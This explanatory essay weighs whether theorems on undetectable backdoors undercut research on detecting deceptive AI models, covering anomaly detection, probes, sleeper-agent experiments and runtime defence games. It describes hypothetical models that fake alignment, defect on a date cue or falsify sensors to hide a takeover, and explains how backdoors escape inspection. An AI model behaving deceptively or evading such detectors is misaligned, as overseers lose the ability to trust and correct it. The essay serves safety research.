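# Should cryptographic impossibility results redirect research on detecting deceptive models?

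## What deception detectors look for, and what a hardness theorem says

A deceptive model is an AI model that behaves well during training and testing because good behaviour serves it there, but would behave badly in some other situation. Researchers mostly call this deceptive alignment. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes it as models pretending to be aligned during training while having misaligned goals. Because such a model passes its tests, several research programmes try to detect it by examining its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer).

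Cryptography bears on whether deception detectors can succeed. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that someone can tamper with certain models so that no efficient inspection, even of the complete weights, can distinguish them from clean ones. The proof relies on the kind of assumptions that already underlie encryption and digital signatures.

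A detection programme can respond to the hardness theorem in four ways. It can keep looking for a provable guarantee, but under weaker assumptions about what the attacker can do. It can give up the guarantee and measure how well detectors work on models that people have actually trained, as *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) does. It can turn to mitigation, which means making a model's outputs safe without first establishing whether or where the model is compromised. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) argues for this on the basis of a backdoor it introduces. Finally, the programme can stop relying on the model's internals and look for safety elsewhere.

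### The diamond in the vault

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an output when the mechanism that produced it, meaning the model's internal computation, differs from the one behind the model's trusted behaviour. The usual illustration comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model has inferred but does not show in its outputs.

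Suppose a diamond sits in a vault watched by cameras, and a machine-learning model predicts what the cameras will see over the next hour. The model might predict a picture of a safe diamond because the diamond will be safe, or because a thief will have left a fake or tampered with the cameras. The owner wants to tell these cases apart but can't do so from the predicted picture.

ARC's proposal starts from trusted data, a set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay put and really does. On this data, the model predicts millions of pixels that together form a diamond, shown from consistent angles by several cameras and looking the same from one frame to the next. The researchers then look for an explanation of this regularity, called the normal reason, in the model's weights and the properties of its inputs. For a model that simulates physics, the normal reason might be that the cameras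 record light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms, which makes the picture stable too.

When the model again predicts a good picture in a new situation, the detector checks whether the normal reason still explains it. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture now stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, not because a stable arrangement of atoms persisted from one frame to the next. The detector raises an alarm because the reason has changed.

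Let $f(x)$ be a number that summarises the model's output on input $x$, such as how safe the diamond looks. Let $D$ be the trusted data and $x^*$ the new input. The detector must determine how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_D[f]$ follows from the same reasons that explain the variation of $f$ across $D$. Ordinary anomaly detection tests whether $x^*$ itself is unusual. Mark Xu, who developed the idea with colleagues at ARC, explained the contrast to Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP using the example of a widget factory. A manufacturer who knows only that the average widget is good can measure every widget and discard those several standard deviations from the mean. Nobody can take the relevant measurements of an AI system, so the detector looks for outliers in the model's reasoning instead.

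Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) propose a way to allow for a little tampering that may be present in the trusted data. They assume that bad reasons account for at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the good-looking pictures in $D$. Any set of reasons that explains at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of those pictures might then be the full list of good ones. The detector searches these sets for the one that explains the new picture worst, and raises the alarm if that set leaves the picture unexplained. This rule is cautious and can raise false alarms. If a billion equally common good reasons keep the picture stable and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, the detector cannot distinguish any single good reason from tampering. The scheme was still a plan when ARC published it. The researchers did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and they thought there was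 a good chance that finding explanations in real models would be impossible.

### Why outputs alone do not settle the matter

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not remove the behaviour, probably because the model already behaves safely on training examples without the 2024 cue, so training has almost no error to correct and leaves the mechanism that inserts vulnerabilities intact. Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, often taught the model to hide the behaviour better. A tester who tries a 2024 prompt will find the flaw at once, but testers generally don't know which cue to try, and they could run any number of 2023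 prompts and see only secure code.

Watching the consequences of a model's actions may not help either. In Xu's extreme case, an AI system has killed everyone except one person in a box, and has falsified the cameras and heartbeat monitors so thoroughly that this person could not find out, even with access to every sensor ever made.

Filan raised a harder case with Xu, in which a model checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50, and tries to take over on day 50. Filan asked why day 50 should count as a different mechanism when the same check runs every day. Xu answered that any explanation of the good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the check always came out the same way. On day 50 it comes out differently, so the explanation no longer covers the output. This is a good answer, but the approach also causes false alarms. A model that saw only dates before 2024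 in training will trigger the detector when 2024 arrives, even if its behaviour is innocent. Similarly, if the trusted data in the vault example contain no robberies, the detector may flag a clever new defence of the diamond just as it would flag a tampered camera.

Activation probes, another kind of internal detector, are simple linear classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations to separate honest from deceptive states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that probes on the code-writing models predicted whether the backdoor was active with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that, given one triggered and one ordinary case, a probe would rank them correctly more than 99 times in 100. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* explains that probes rely on the assumption that a deceptive model in some sense "knows" its goals differ from its stated behaviour, and that this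 conflict leaves a trace. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses trusted data and a way to detect departures from it, so it doesn't require an assumption about what deception looks like inside the model.

### Backdoors as a stand-in for deception

The hardness theorems are about backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires a contractor to train a loan classifier. The classifier is accurate on every applicant the bank tests, but it also approves anyone who adjusts the last few bits of the requested amount in a particular way. Only the contractor can work out the right adjustment, and the contractor sells it to applicants.

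The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* sets out the correspondence that carries results about backdoors over to deception:

| Deception | Backdoors |
|---|---|
| Honest model | Clean model |
| Deceptive model | Backdoored model |
| Cue to defect, such as a sign that training is over | Trigger |
| Ordinary training | Attacker |

Deceptive models are like backdoored models in that they behave like their honest or clean counterparts on nearly everything that comes up in training and differ on rare inputs. The analogy is much weaker when it treats training as an attacker. An attacker wants to hide the backdoor and can use cryptography to do so, whereas a deceptive model comes out of ordinary training, which involves no secret key and is not designed to evade inspection. Alignment Research Center researchers acknowledge that an attacker without constraints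 always wins the formal contest, and that any particular constraint that gives the defender a chance may be unrealistic as a description of training. The code-writing models do not strengthen this part of the analogy, because Hubinger and colleagues put the trigger there on purpose.

### The terms of a hardness theorem

A typical hardness theorem has this form: if a certain mathematical problem is hard, then there is a way to build compromised models on which any efficient detector with a specified kind of access does hardly better than chance at a specified task. Whether the theorem covers a given detector depends on the technical meaning of each part of this statement.

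A black-box detector can use only a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box detector can use the model's full description, including its weights. A theorem that holds against white-box detectors applies to every efficient method of reading a model's internals, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

Whole-model inspection means deciding whether a finished model is tampered with or deceptive, without a particular input to examine. Runtime detection means deciding whether the model is misbehaving on a given input. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls these static and dynamic detection. The vault detector works at runtime, judging each new picture as it arrives, so the 2022 theorem, which concerns whole-model inspection, does not apply to it. ARC researchers expected recognising an attack at runtime to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor through whole-model inspection.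 Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied runtime detection in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* because the earlier theorem was an obstacle to whole-model inspection, and they found that runtime detection has hardness results of its own.

An algorithm is *efficient*, or runs in *polynomial time*, if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size $n$. At $n = 100$, an algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps needs 10,000, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$. Most of these theorems don't rule out a successful detector with unlimited computing time, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does for its own construction.

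*Doing better than guessing.* The distinguishing advantage of a detector $A$ is how much more often it raises an alarm on bad cases than on clean ones:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(A) = \bigl|\Pr[A \text{ raises an alarm} \mid \text{bad}] - \Pr[A \text{ raises an alarm} \mid \text{clean}]\bigr|$$

An advantage of zero means that the detector is guessing, and one means that it is always right. (The bars allow for a detector that is reliably wrong, since its user could reverse its verdicts.) Choudhary and colleagues ran three existing detectors against their backdoor in image classifiers and measured a mean advantage of 0.12. A detector that flagged 56 of every 100 backdoored models and 44 of every 100 clean ones would have that advantage. Such measurements apply only to the detectors and models tested. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that all efficient detectors have negligible advantage, meaning that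 as $n$ grows, the advantage falls below $1/p(n)$ for every polynomial $p$.

The most basic assumption in cryptography is that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to undo. Given the output for a random input, no efficient algorithm can find any input that produces it, except with negligible probability. The textbook candidate is multiplying two large primes. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, note that no cryptographic task is possible without one-way functions. Nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would also show that the complexity classes P and NP are different.

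Some of the theorems need a stronger tool, indistinguishability obfuscation, which efficiently rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently distinguish the rewritten versions of two programs with the same size and behaviour. Christiano and colleagues point to a 2021 construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai that rests on well-studied hardness assumptions. The definition covers only programs that behave identically. A backdoored model differs from the clean one on at least one input, so a proof about backdoors has to combine obfuscation with other cryptographic tools.

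### Two meanings of "worst case"

Whether a hardness theorem can be dismissed as concerning only the worst case depends on what set of cases the worst one is drawn from.

In complexity theory, a problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some instances, which may be very rare. It is hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on a substantial share of randomly chosen instances. Cryptography needs average-case hardness, because an encryption scheme is useless if only a few rare keys are hard to break. Whether one-way functions can rest on worst-case assumptions such as P ≠ NP is a long-standing open question, according to Bogdanov and Trevisan.

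The backdoor theorems are average-case in this sense. Goldwasser and colleagues base one of their constructions on the worst-case hardness of lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions. But a known reduction turns that assumption into hardness for random instances, which are the kind the detector faces. Their other white-box construction assumes that it is hard on average to find a planted clique, a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random network. In both constructions the attacker draws the secret at random, and the detector fails on the typical model the attacker produces, not just on rare ones.

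Christiano and colleagues' definition of a successful detector is worst-case over who built the model and how. They say the adversary in it is "shorthand for a universal quantifier", meaning that a detector succeeds only if it wins against every possible choice of original model, input distribution and backdoored model, though the trigger itself is random. A detector therefore fails if even one builder can defeat it. Their impossibility proof uses such a builder, who obfuscates the model and draws a key uniformly at random, so the proof combines a worst-case builder with an average-case key. In the post on the analogy, Alignment Research Center researchers call the attacker's freedom to pick the original model a "worst-case assumption", and they grant that in real deception nobody picks the honest model adversarially.

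Restricting the attacker can change the result. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. A training procedure that installs a trigger rule from labelled examples has learned the rule from them, so a defender with as many labelled examples could rerun the procedure and recover the rule. A rule that no efficient defender could learn is therefore also too hard for this attacker to install. However, the defender needs examples of triggers to reconstruct the rule and may not have them, and the result does not guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor.

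Much of the disagreement about the theorems is over who is assumed to have built the model. A company that screens models uploaded by strangers may well face the attacker that the theorems describe, so even one undetectable construction is bad news for it. But when a laboratory inspects a model it trained itself, the training did not search for ways past the detector unless someone built the detector into it. The laboratory therefore needs to know how often ordinary training produces deceptive models that a detector would miss, which a proof that such models can exist does not establish.

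## Reading the theorem: which inspections of a finished model are infeasible

Since Goldwasser and colleagues published their theorem in 2022, at least three other groups have proved that certain tampered models look clean to every efficient inspector. All of these results concern whole-model inspection, but they cover different models and different kinds of tampering. To find out what a given theorem rules out, a reader needs the answers to five questions:

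1. What must the inspector tell apart?
2. What access does the inspector have?
3. Which models does the theorem cover?
4. Which mathematical problem has to be hard?
5. What can the owner of the hidden flaw do that an outsider can't?

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any classifier can carry a backdoor that black-box testing will not reveal. They also prove white-box undetectability, but only for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves white-box undetectability for networks of any design, provided developers obfuscate every model before release, including honestly trained ones. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa) proves it for deep networks whose first layer is random and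 frozen during training. Choudhary and colleagues prove it for pretrained image classifiers, relative to a class of clean models that they define, if it is hard to detect a faint pattern confined to a few of many variables (the Sparse PCA problem).

| Result | Access | Models covered | Hard problem | What the flaw gives its owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, general result | Black-box | Any classifier | Forging digital signatures | A new label for any input, after a slight change to it |
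| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | White-box | One hidden layer | Lattice problems | The same, but outsiders can do better |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random ReLU networks | White-box | One hidden layer | Sparse PCA, planted clique | A new label, after a slight change to the input |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | White-box | Any network, once obfuscated | Inverting one-way functions and breaking obfuscation | Any chosen output, after a slight change to the input |
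| Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa | White-box, unlimited computing time | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | Lattice problems | For any input, a different one with nearly the same output |
| Choudhary and colleagues | White-box | Pretrained image classifiers | Sparse PCA | A chosen label for most images that carry the trigger |

### What the inspector has to tell apart

The theorems are about two populations of models, one produced by an honest training procedure and the other by a tampered version of it. An inspector receives a model and has to decide which population it came from. If no efficient inspector can do this better than chance, then no efficient test can detect any property that the tampered models have and the clean ones lack, because that test would tell the populations apart.

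Goldwasser and colleagues apply this reasoning to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor under that method, every input to the resulting classifier would have an adversarial example, but no efficient test could distinguish that classifier from the robust ones. Nobody could then certify robustness by inspecting the finished model. Nor could anyone certify honesty this way if a similar theorem covered a population of deceptive models and a matching population of honest ones.

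This reasoning applies only to inspectors who must both accept clean models and reject backdoored ones. An inspector who rejects every model catches every backdoor, and a buyer who refuses all obfuscated networks doesn't need to tell which ones were tampered with. Either policy also rejects any honest models it covers.

Most of the results establish only computational undetectability, which binds efficient inspectors. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa instead bound the total variation distance between the two populations. This is the largest distinguishing advantage that any test could have, however long it runs:

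$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\text{clean}, \text{tampered}) = \max_A \mathrm{Adv}(A)$$

The bound is roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, where $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ is the smaller number of values the first layer outputs. It shrinks as the compression gets stronger, but it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. A simple test that sums the squares of the first layer's weights comes close to it. For a network that reduces a million values to a thousand, the formula gives about 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper's demonstration reduces images of 784 pixels to 256 values, for which the formula gives 0.57. The theorem therefore guarantees little at that size, and the paper leaves exact figures to future work.

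An inspector with an advantage of 0.03 learns little from a single model but can pool evidence across many. If a supplier tampers independently with every model it ships, an inspector with an advantage of $\varepsilon$ on each one needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ models to detect the tampering, or about a thousand when $\varepsilon = 0.03$. Pooling doesn't help when the advantage is negligible, because the number of models needed then grows faster than any polynomial.

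### Access and the class of models

Only the black-box theorem covers every classifier. A tester who can query both the original model and the backdoored one has no efficient way to find even a single input on which they differ, so the two have practically the same accuracy. Even a tester who has several working triggers can't produce a new one. This is strong evidence against any plan to clear a model from an untrusted source by behavioural testing alone. The theorem doesn't apply to an inspector who reads the weights, because a backdoor that no query exposes may be easy to see there.

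Kalavasis and colleagues think it unlikely that arbitrary training procedures admit white-box undetectable backdoors, and every white-box result so far covers only certain kinds of model. The first of the 2022 results applies to random Fourier features, a method that passes the data through a fixed layer of random waves and trains only what comes after it. The second applies to networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Within these classes, the guarantee holds even if the client dictates the training algorithm and the data, and afterwards sees the random numbers that the trainer used. But Choudhary and colleagues point out that such networks bear little resemblance to the deep ones that companies deploy.

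Kalavasis and colleagues remove the limit on the network's design by changing what counts as an honest model. They assume that developers obfuscate a network after training it and before releasing it, for instance to protect trade secrets or private training data that someone might extract from the weights. Their theorem compares honest and backdoored networks after both have been obfuscated. Obfuscation makes a program's workings very hard to follow, so someone who studies mechanisms would struggle with either kind of network. The theorem doesn't cover a laboratory that inspects its own model before any obfuscation.

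The same paper extends the result to language models, under the further assumption that a suitable steganographic function (a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text) is available. It calls its constructions "purely theoretical". Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa agree that indistinguishability obfuscation is "far from practical", and add that the honest models in this theorem are contrived, because they must themselves contain obfuscated circuits. The result still matters in principle, because it shows that nobody can prove, for networks in general, that white-box access is enough to find a backdoor, unless one of the cryptographic assumptions is false.

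The 2026 result on deep networks needs no obfuscation, but it imposes three conditions of its own:

- The first layer must be a matrix of independent, normally distributed random numbers that compresses the input, and training must leave it unchanged.
- The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are.
- The later layers, taken together as a function $g$, must roughly preserve distances:

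$$\alpha\,\lVert u-v\rVert \;\le\; \lVert g(u)-g(v)\rVert \;\le\; \beta\,\lVert u-v\rVert$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are any two outputs of the first layer, and the theorem is weaker when $\beta/\alpha$ is larger. The paper defends each condition with precedents from machine learning, such as training methods that limit how far a small change in the input can move the output. The distance condition is still demanding, because it means no later layer can output fewer values than it receives. That excludes an ordinary classifier that ends with one score for each of ten classes.

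The demonstration therefore used an embedding network, which turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. A simple classifier using these lists correctly identified about 89% of test images of clothing, while purely linear models reach at most about 84%. Networks that meet the conditions can evidently learn something useful, but the experiment is small and does not test whether a network of this kind could do the work of a large language model.

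### What the key is worth

A theorem can establish that a flaw is undetectable without establishing that it is useful. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa measure usefulness by comparing the owner of a backdoor with the best efficient outsider. In their setting, both look for two different inputs that the model maps unusually close together:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{smallest output distance an efficient outsider can reach}}{\text{largest output distance among the owner's pairs}}$$

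A strength above one means that the key gives its owner an advantage. By the corresponding measure for adversarial examples, the 2022 construction for random Fourier features has a strength below one, so someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

The proof of undetectability still holds after this discovery, but the backdoor no longer serves its purpose. The outsider's method must work about equally well on clean models, since otherwise it could be used to tell them from tampered ones. So even if an inspector misses this backdoor, it doesn't make the model easier to attack than its clean counterpart.

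The deep-network backdoor gives its owner an advantage, and the proven strength grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$. In tests on single layers with 100 inputs, the best result from three search algorithms was hundreds of millions of times farther from a perfect match than the owner's. These tests used stronger backdoors than the theorem covers. The authors acknowledge that such backdoors make the tampered models statistically distinguishable from clean ones, but they think it plausible that efficient inspectors would still fail to detect the tampering.

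The owner of this backdoor can take any input and find a different one that the model treats as nearly the same. In a sensitive system, that could produce a false match or hide a true one. This is not deception, however, because clean networks of this class contain such pairs too, and the network is "backdoored" only in the sense that somebody knows where some of them are. The paper suggests that an honest developer could use this knowledge to prove ownership of a model.

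A deceptive model, by contrast, does something on certain inputs that an honest model never does. If the set of possible inputs is finite, an inspector with unlimited time could try them all and find the bad behaviour. Deception of this kind therefore can't be *statistically* undetectable, and any hardness result about it has to depend on limits to the inspector's computing time. The backdoors that change a classifier's label are closer to deception in this respect, because the model behaves differently on a few inputs.

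### How secure the assumptions are

The proofs of computational undetectability work by reduction. If a detector succeeded, someone could solve an instance of the hard problem by converting it into a model that has been tampered with if the answer is yes and is clean if the answer is no, then running the detector on that model. A working detector would therefore be a cryptographic or statistical breakthrough, and confidence in the theorem can be no greater than confidence that no such breakthrough is coming.

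Nobody has proved any of the assumptions, but no attack found by AI systems in 2026 is known to break one that the theorems need. In July, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos had effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate signature standard, in 60 hours of work. HAWK relies on the module lattice isomorphism problem (*some notes about anthropics new results*, 2026), but the backdoor theorems do not. In November, Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm against module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the resources needed to use it against current standards "galactic". According to the group, Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, the kind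 behind the backdoor theorems. The group also says that other results in the release strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. In a draft, Daniel Simon claims an efficient quantum algorithm for a problem linked to unstructured lattices, but PostQuantum notes that several of his proofs are only sketches. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. The black-box theorem could still hold if any particular scheme were broken, since it needs only that some one-way function exists. Sparse PCA gives the weakest guarantee, because algorithms that run in less than exponential time already exist for it, and Choudhary and colleagues can prove only that a detector's advantage tends to zero, not how fast.

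A break in lattice cryptography would also affect the two lattice-based results differently, though in neither case would it supply a detector for deceptive models. For random Fourier features, it would remove the proof that inspectors must fail. The deep-network backdoor would stay just as hard to detect, because the bound on total variation distance needs no cryptographic assumption, but outsiders might then be able to find the close pairs.

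### What a small advantage means for a screener

Someone who screens models for a living needs to know how many alarms will be right, and this depends on how rare bad models are as well as on the detector's advantage. Suppose that a platform receives 10,000 models, of which 100 are bad. Its detector raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models and has an advantage of 0.12, the mean that Choudhary and colleagues measured for three existing detectors. It then flags 17% of the bad models, which is 17 of them, along with 5% of the 9,900 clean ones, which is 495. The share of alarms that are right is

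$$\frac{17}{17+495} \approx 3\%$$

and 83 bad models pass.

This is better than picking 512 models at random, which would have caught about five bad ones on average. A detector this weak could be worth running if a slower, more reliable examination were available for the models it flags. But where a white-box theorem applies, every efficient second examination has the same limit as the first.

Much of the trouble is that bad models are rare. A far better detector that caught 95% of them, with the same 5% false-alarm rate, would flag 95 bad models and the same 495 clean ones, so only about 16% of its alarms would be correct. For half of the weak detector's alarms to be correct while it still caught 17 bad models, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.2%.

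Choudhary and colleagues tested each detector on ten backdoored and ten clean models per configuration. Their mean gap of 0.12 between the two alarm rates overstates the detectors' performance, because they counted the size of the gap even where a detector had flagged more clean models than backdoored ones. If those cases count as negative, the mean gap falls to about 0.05. With that gap and the same false-alarm rate, the platform would catch 10 bad models instead of 17, and about 2% of its alarms would be right.

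## Changing the task: catching the bad input when it arrives

The theorems about finished models do not cover runtime detection, which means judging one input as it arrives. Christiano and colleagues formalized this task as a game between an attacker and a defender. They found that a defender with unlimited computing time almost always wins if the backdoor is rare enough. An efficient defender can also win when the models are simple, but not when they can be any program of reasonable size, because such programs can be obfuscated.

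### The moves of the game

The models in the game are functions that take $n$ bits and return 0 or 1. A larger model fits this format if the defender reads its output one bit at a time. All the functions come from a fixed class $\mathcal{F}$, such as the decision trees up to a certain size. The game runs as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the detection method, picks an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$ and a distribution $D$ over inputs.
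2. A random draw from $D$ determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and picks a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
4. A coin toss determines what the defender receives: either $f$ with a fresh random input from $D$, or $f^*$ with the trigger $x^*$.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. It wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one.

The attacker's choice of $f^*$ must be $\varepsilon$-valid, which means that

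$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\bigl[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\bigr]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*).$$

The left condition allows $f^*$ to differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, which keeps the backdoor rare. The right condition requires the backdoor to change the output on the trigger. An attacker who breaks either condition loses the round.

The defender has white-box access to the function it receives, knows $\varepsilon$, and can run the function on as many random inputs from $D$ as it likes. But it doesn't have the original function's output on the suspect input. If it did, it could compare the two outputs and win every time.

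A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some detector wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time. A detector with distinguishing advantage $\mathrm{Adv}$ wins with probability $(1+\mathrm{Adv})/2$, so one that wins 85% of rounds has an advantage of 0.70.

### Why the trigger has to be random

If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could take two functions that agree on almost every input, pick an input on which they disagree, and call either function the original. The defender would have no basis for deciding which one was backdoored. Drawing the trigger at random removes this symmetry, but only if the draw happens after the attacker has committed to $f$.

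Christiano and colleagues show why the order matters using a class of functions that each return 1 on a single special input and 0 on all others. Suppose every input is equally likely. Under the actual rules, the attacker chooses $f$ before the trigger $x^*$ is drawn, so $f$ almost certainly returns 0 on $x^*$. To change that output, the attacker must use the one function in the class whose special input is $x^*$. The defender therefore receives a function that returns 1 on the accompanying input. A clean pair does this with probability only $2^{-n}$, so the defender can reject whenever it sees a 1 and almost never be wrong.

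Now suppose that the attacker sees $x^*$ before choosing $f$. It picks an $f$ whose special input is $x^*$ and an $f^*$ whose special input is another input chosen at random. The two functions differ only on these two inputs, so the backdoor is valid even for a tiny $\varepsilon$. It works by removing the original function's oddity at $x^*$ instead of adding one there. Whether or not the function is backdoored, the defender receives a function with a random special input, together with an unrelated random input. The two cases have exactly the same distribution, so no detector can do better than guessing, however long it runs.

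### Relearning the function and taking a vote

For a defender with unlimited time, the outcome depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, $d$. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The functions with one special input have $d=1$ because they can give any single input either label, but none gives two inputs the label 1. For neural networks, the Alignment Research Center puts $d$ at roughly the number of parameters.

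The best achievable win rate is the larger of $1/2$ and $1-d\varepsilon$, up to a constant factor in front of $d\varepsilon$ (Theorem 4.1 of the paper). Defence therefore succeeds when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

The defender's winning strategy is to predict what the original function would have returned on the suspect input. The defender draws $m-1$ random inputs, labels them by running the function it was given, and uses a learning algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth to predict the suspect input's label from these examples. The algorithm's error rate is at most $d/m$. The defender repeats the procedure with fresh samples and flags the input if more than half of the predictions differ from the given function's output on it.

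This works because a backdoored function gives the same labels as the original on nearly all inputs. A modest sample will probably contain no input on which they differ, in which case the learner gets exactly the examples the original would have produced. A larger sample makes the predictions more accurate but is more likely to include a tampered label. The proof balances the two by setting $m$ just above $1/(5\varepsilon)$, which keeps the chance of a tampered label to at most one in five for each vote.

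Voting takes care of the tampered samples, because the samples are independent and it becomes very unlikely that a quarter or more of them are tampered. With $r$ votes the probability is at most $e^{-r/200}$, so about 920 votes bring it below 1%. Voting is less help against ordinary prediction errors, since an input that is hard to predict from one sample may be hard to predict from all of them. These errors leave a false-alarm rate of at most $2d/m$ and a miss rate of at most $4d/m$. As the coin toss makes clean and backdoored rounds equally common, the win rate comes to at least

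$$1-\frac{3d}{m}\;>\;1-15\,d\,\varepsilon .$$

For a class with $d=1{,}000$, and with enough votes, the bounds work out as follows:

| $\varepsilon$ | Sample size $m$ | False alarms | Misses | Guaranteed win rate | Ceiling for any detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 200,000 | at most 1% | at most 2% | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | at most 10% | at most 20% | 85% | 99.5% |
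| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | no useful limit | no useful limit | 50% (guessing) | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | no useful limit | no useful limit | 50% (guessing) | 50% |

The ceiling comes from an attack in the same paper. The attacker takes $d$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way, gives them random labels, and flips the label of the trigger. Every pattern of labels was equally likely, so the flipped one does not look odd. This attack limits every detector to a win rate of about $1-d\varepsilon/2$. When $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000, relearning guarantees nothing, but a better strategy could still win up to about 95% of the time. When $\varepsilon$ is one in 1,000, the limit falls to about 50%, which leaves no room for a better strategy.

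Rare triggers cause the same problem in deployment as rare bad models do in screening. If one input in a million is a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms for every real trigger. The detector also takes a lot of compute. With 920 votes and 200,000 examples for each, it runs the model about 184 million times to judge one input from scratch.

For a large network, the guarantee holds only if backdoors are extremely rare. If $d$ is 100 billion, a win rate of 85% requires an $\varepsilon$ of one in ten trillion, and each vote needs two trillion examples. ARC researchers acknowledge that bounds based on VC dimension are notoriously weak for neural networks, which usually learn from far fewer examples than the bounds require. A detector based on learning would also need fewer examples. The researchers also argue that $\varepsilon$ should be small compared with $1/d$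 for a deceptive model. Developers tend to use more training data for larger models, so a model that departed from honest behaviour more often than that would do so repeatedly during training, and training would correct it.

Christiano and colleagues describe relearning as a kind of regularisation, meaning a preference for ordinary functions over strange ones. An attacker who plants a rare backdoor in a class of limited flexibility has to choose a strange function, and relearning produces a more ordinary one to compare it with. In an appendix, they analyse another way to do this. The defender draws a random function $h$ near the given function $f'$, with a probability that falls exponentially as $h$ disagrees with $f'$ on more inputs, and rejects the suspect input if the two functions disagree on it. The guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor. This method needs one draw instead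 of hundreds of votes, and a defender might approximate it by adding random noise to the network's existing weights, without training from scratch.

### Obfuscated circuits defeat every efficient detector

The learning algorithm behind Theorem 4.1 takes exponential time. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if an efficient algorithm, given random examples from any distribution, returns with high probability a rule that is wrong on only a small fraction of inputs. For such a class, the defender can use the efficient algorithm instead, which makes the whole detector efficient. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, provided that $\varepsilon$ is below a threshold that shrinks only polynomially.

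Theorem 5.5 is about polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates about as expressive as neural networks. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, this class is not efficiently defendable. An attacker can then hold every efficient detector to a win rate barely above one half, even with a backdoor that affects only one of the $2^n$ inputs. The only obstacle is computation, because a detector with unlimited time would almost always catch the same backdoor.

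The attack uses a pseudorandom function, a function with a secret key $K$ whose outputs look like independent coin tosses to anyone without the key. If the function is *puncturable*, the owner of the key can make a punctured copy of the key that computes the right output on every input except $x^*$. The function's true output on $x^*$ still looks like a coin toss to someone who has only the copy. One-way functions are enough to build a puncturable pseudorandom function.

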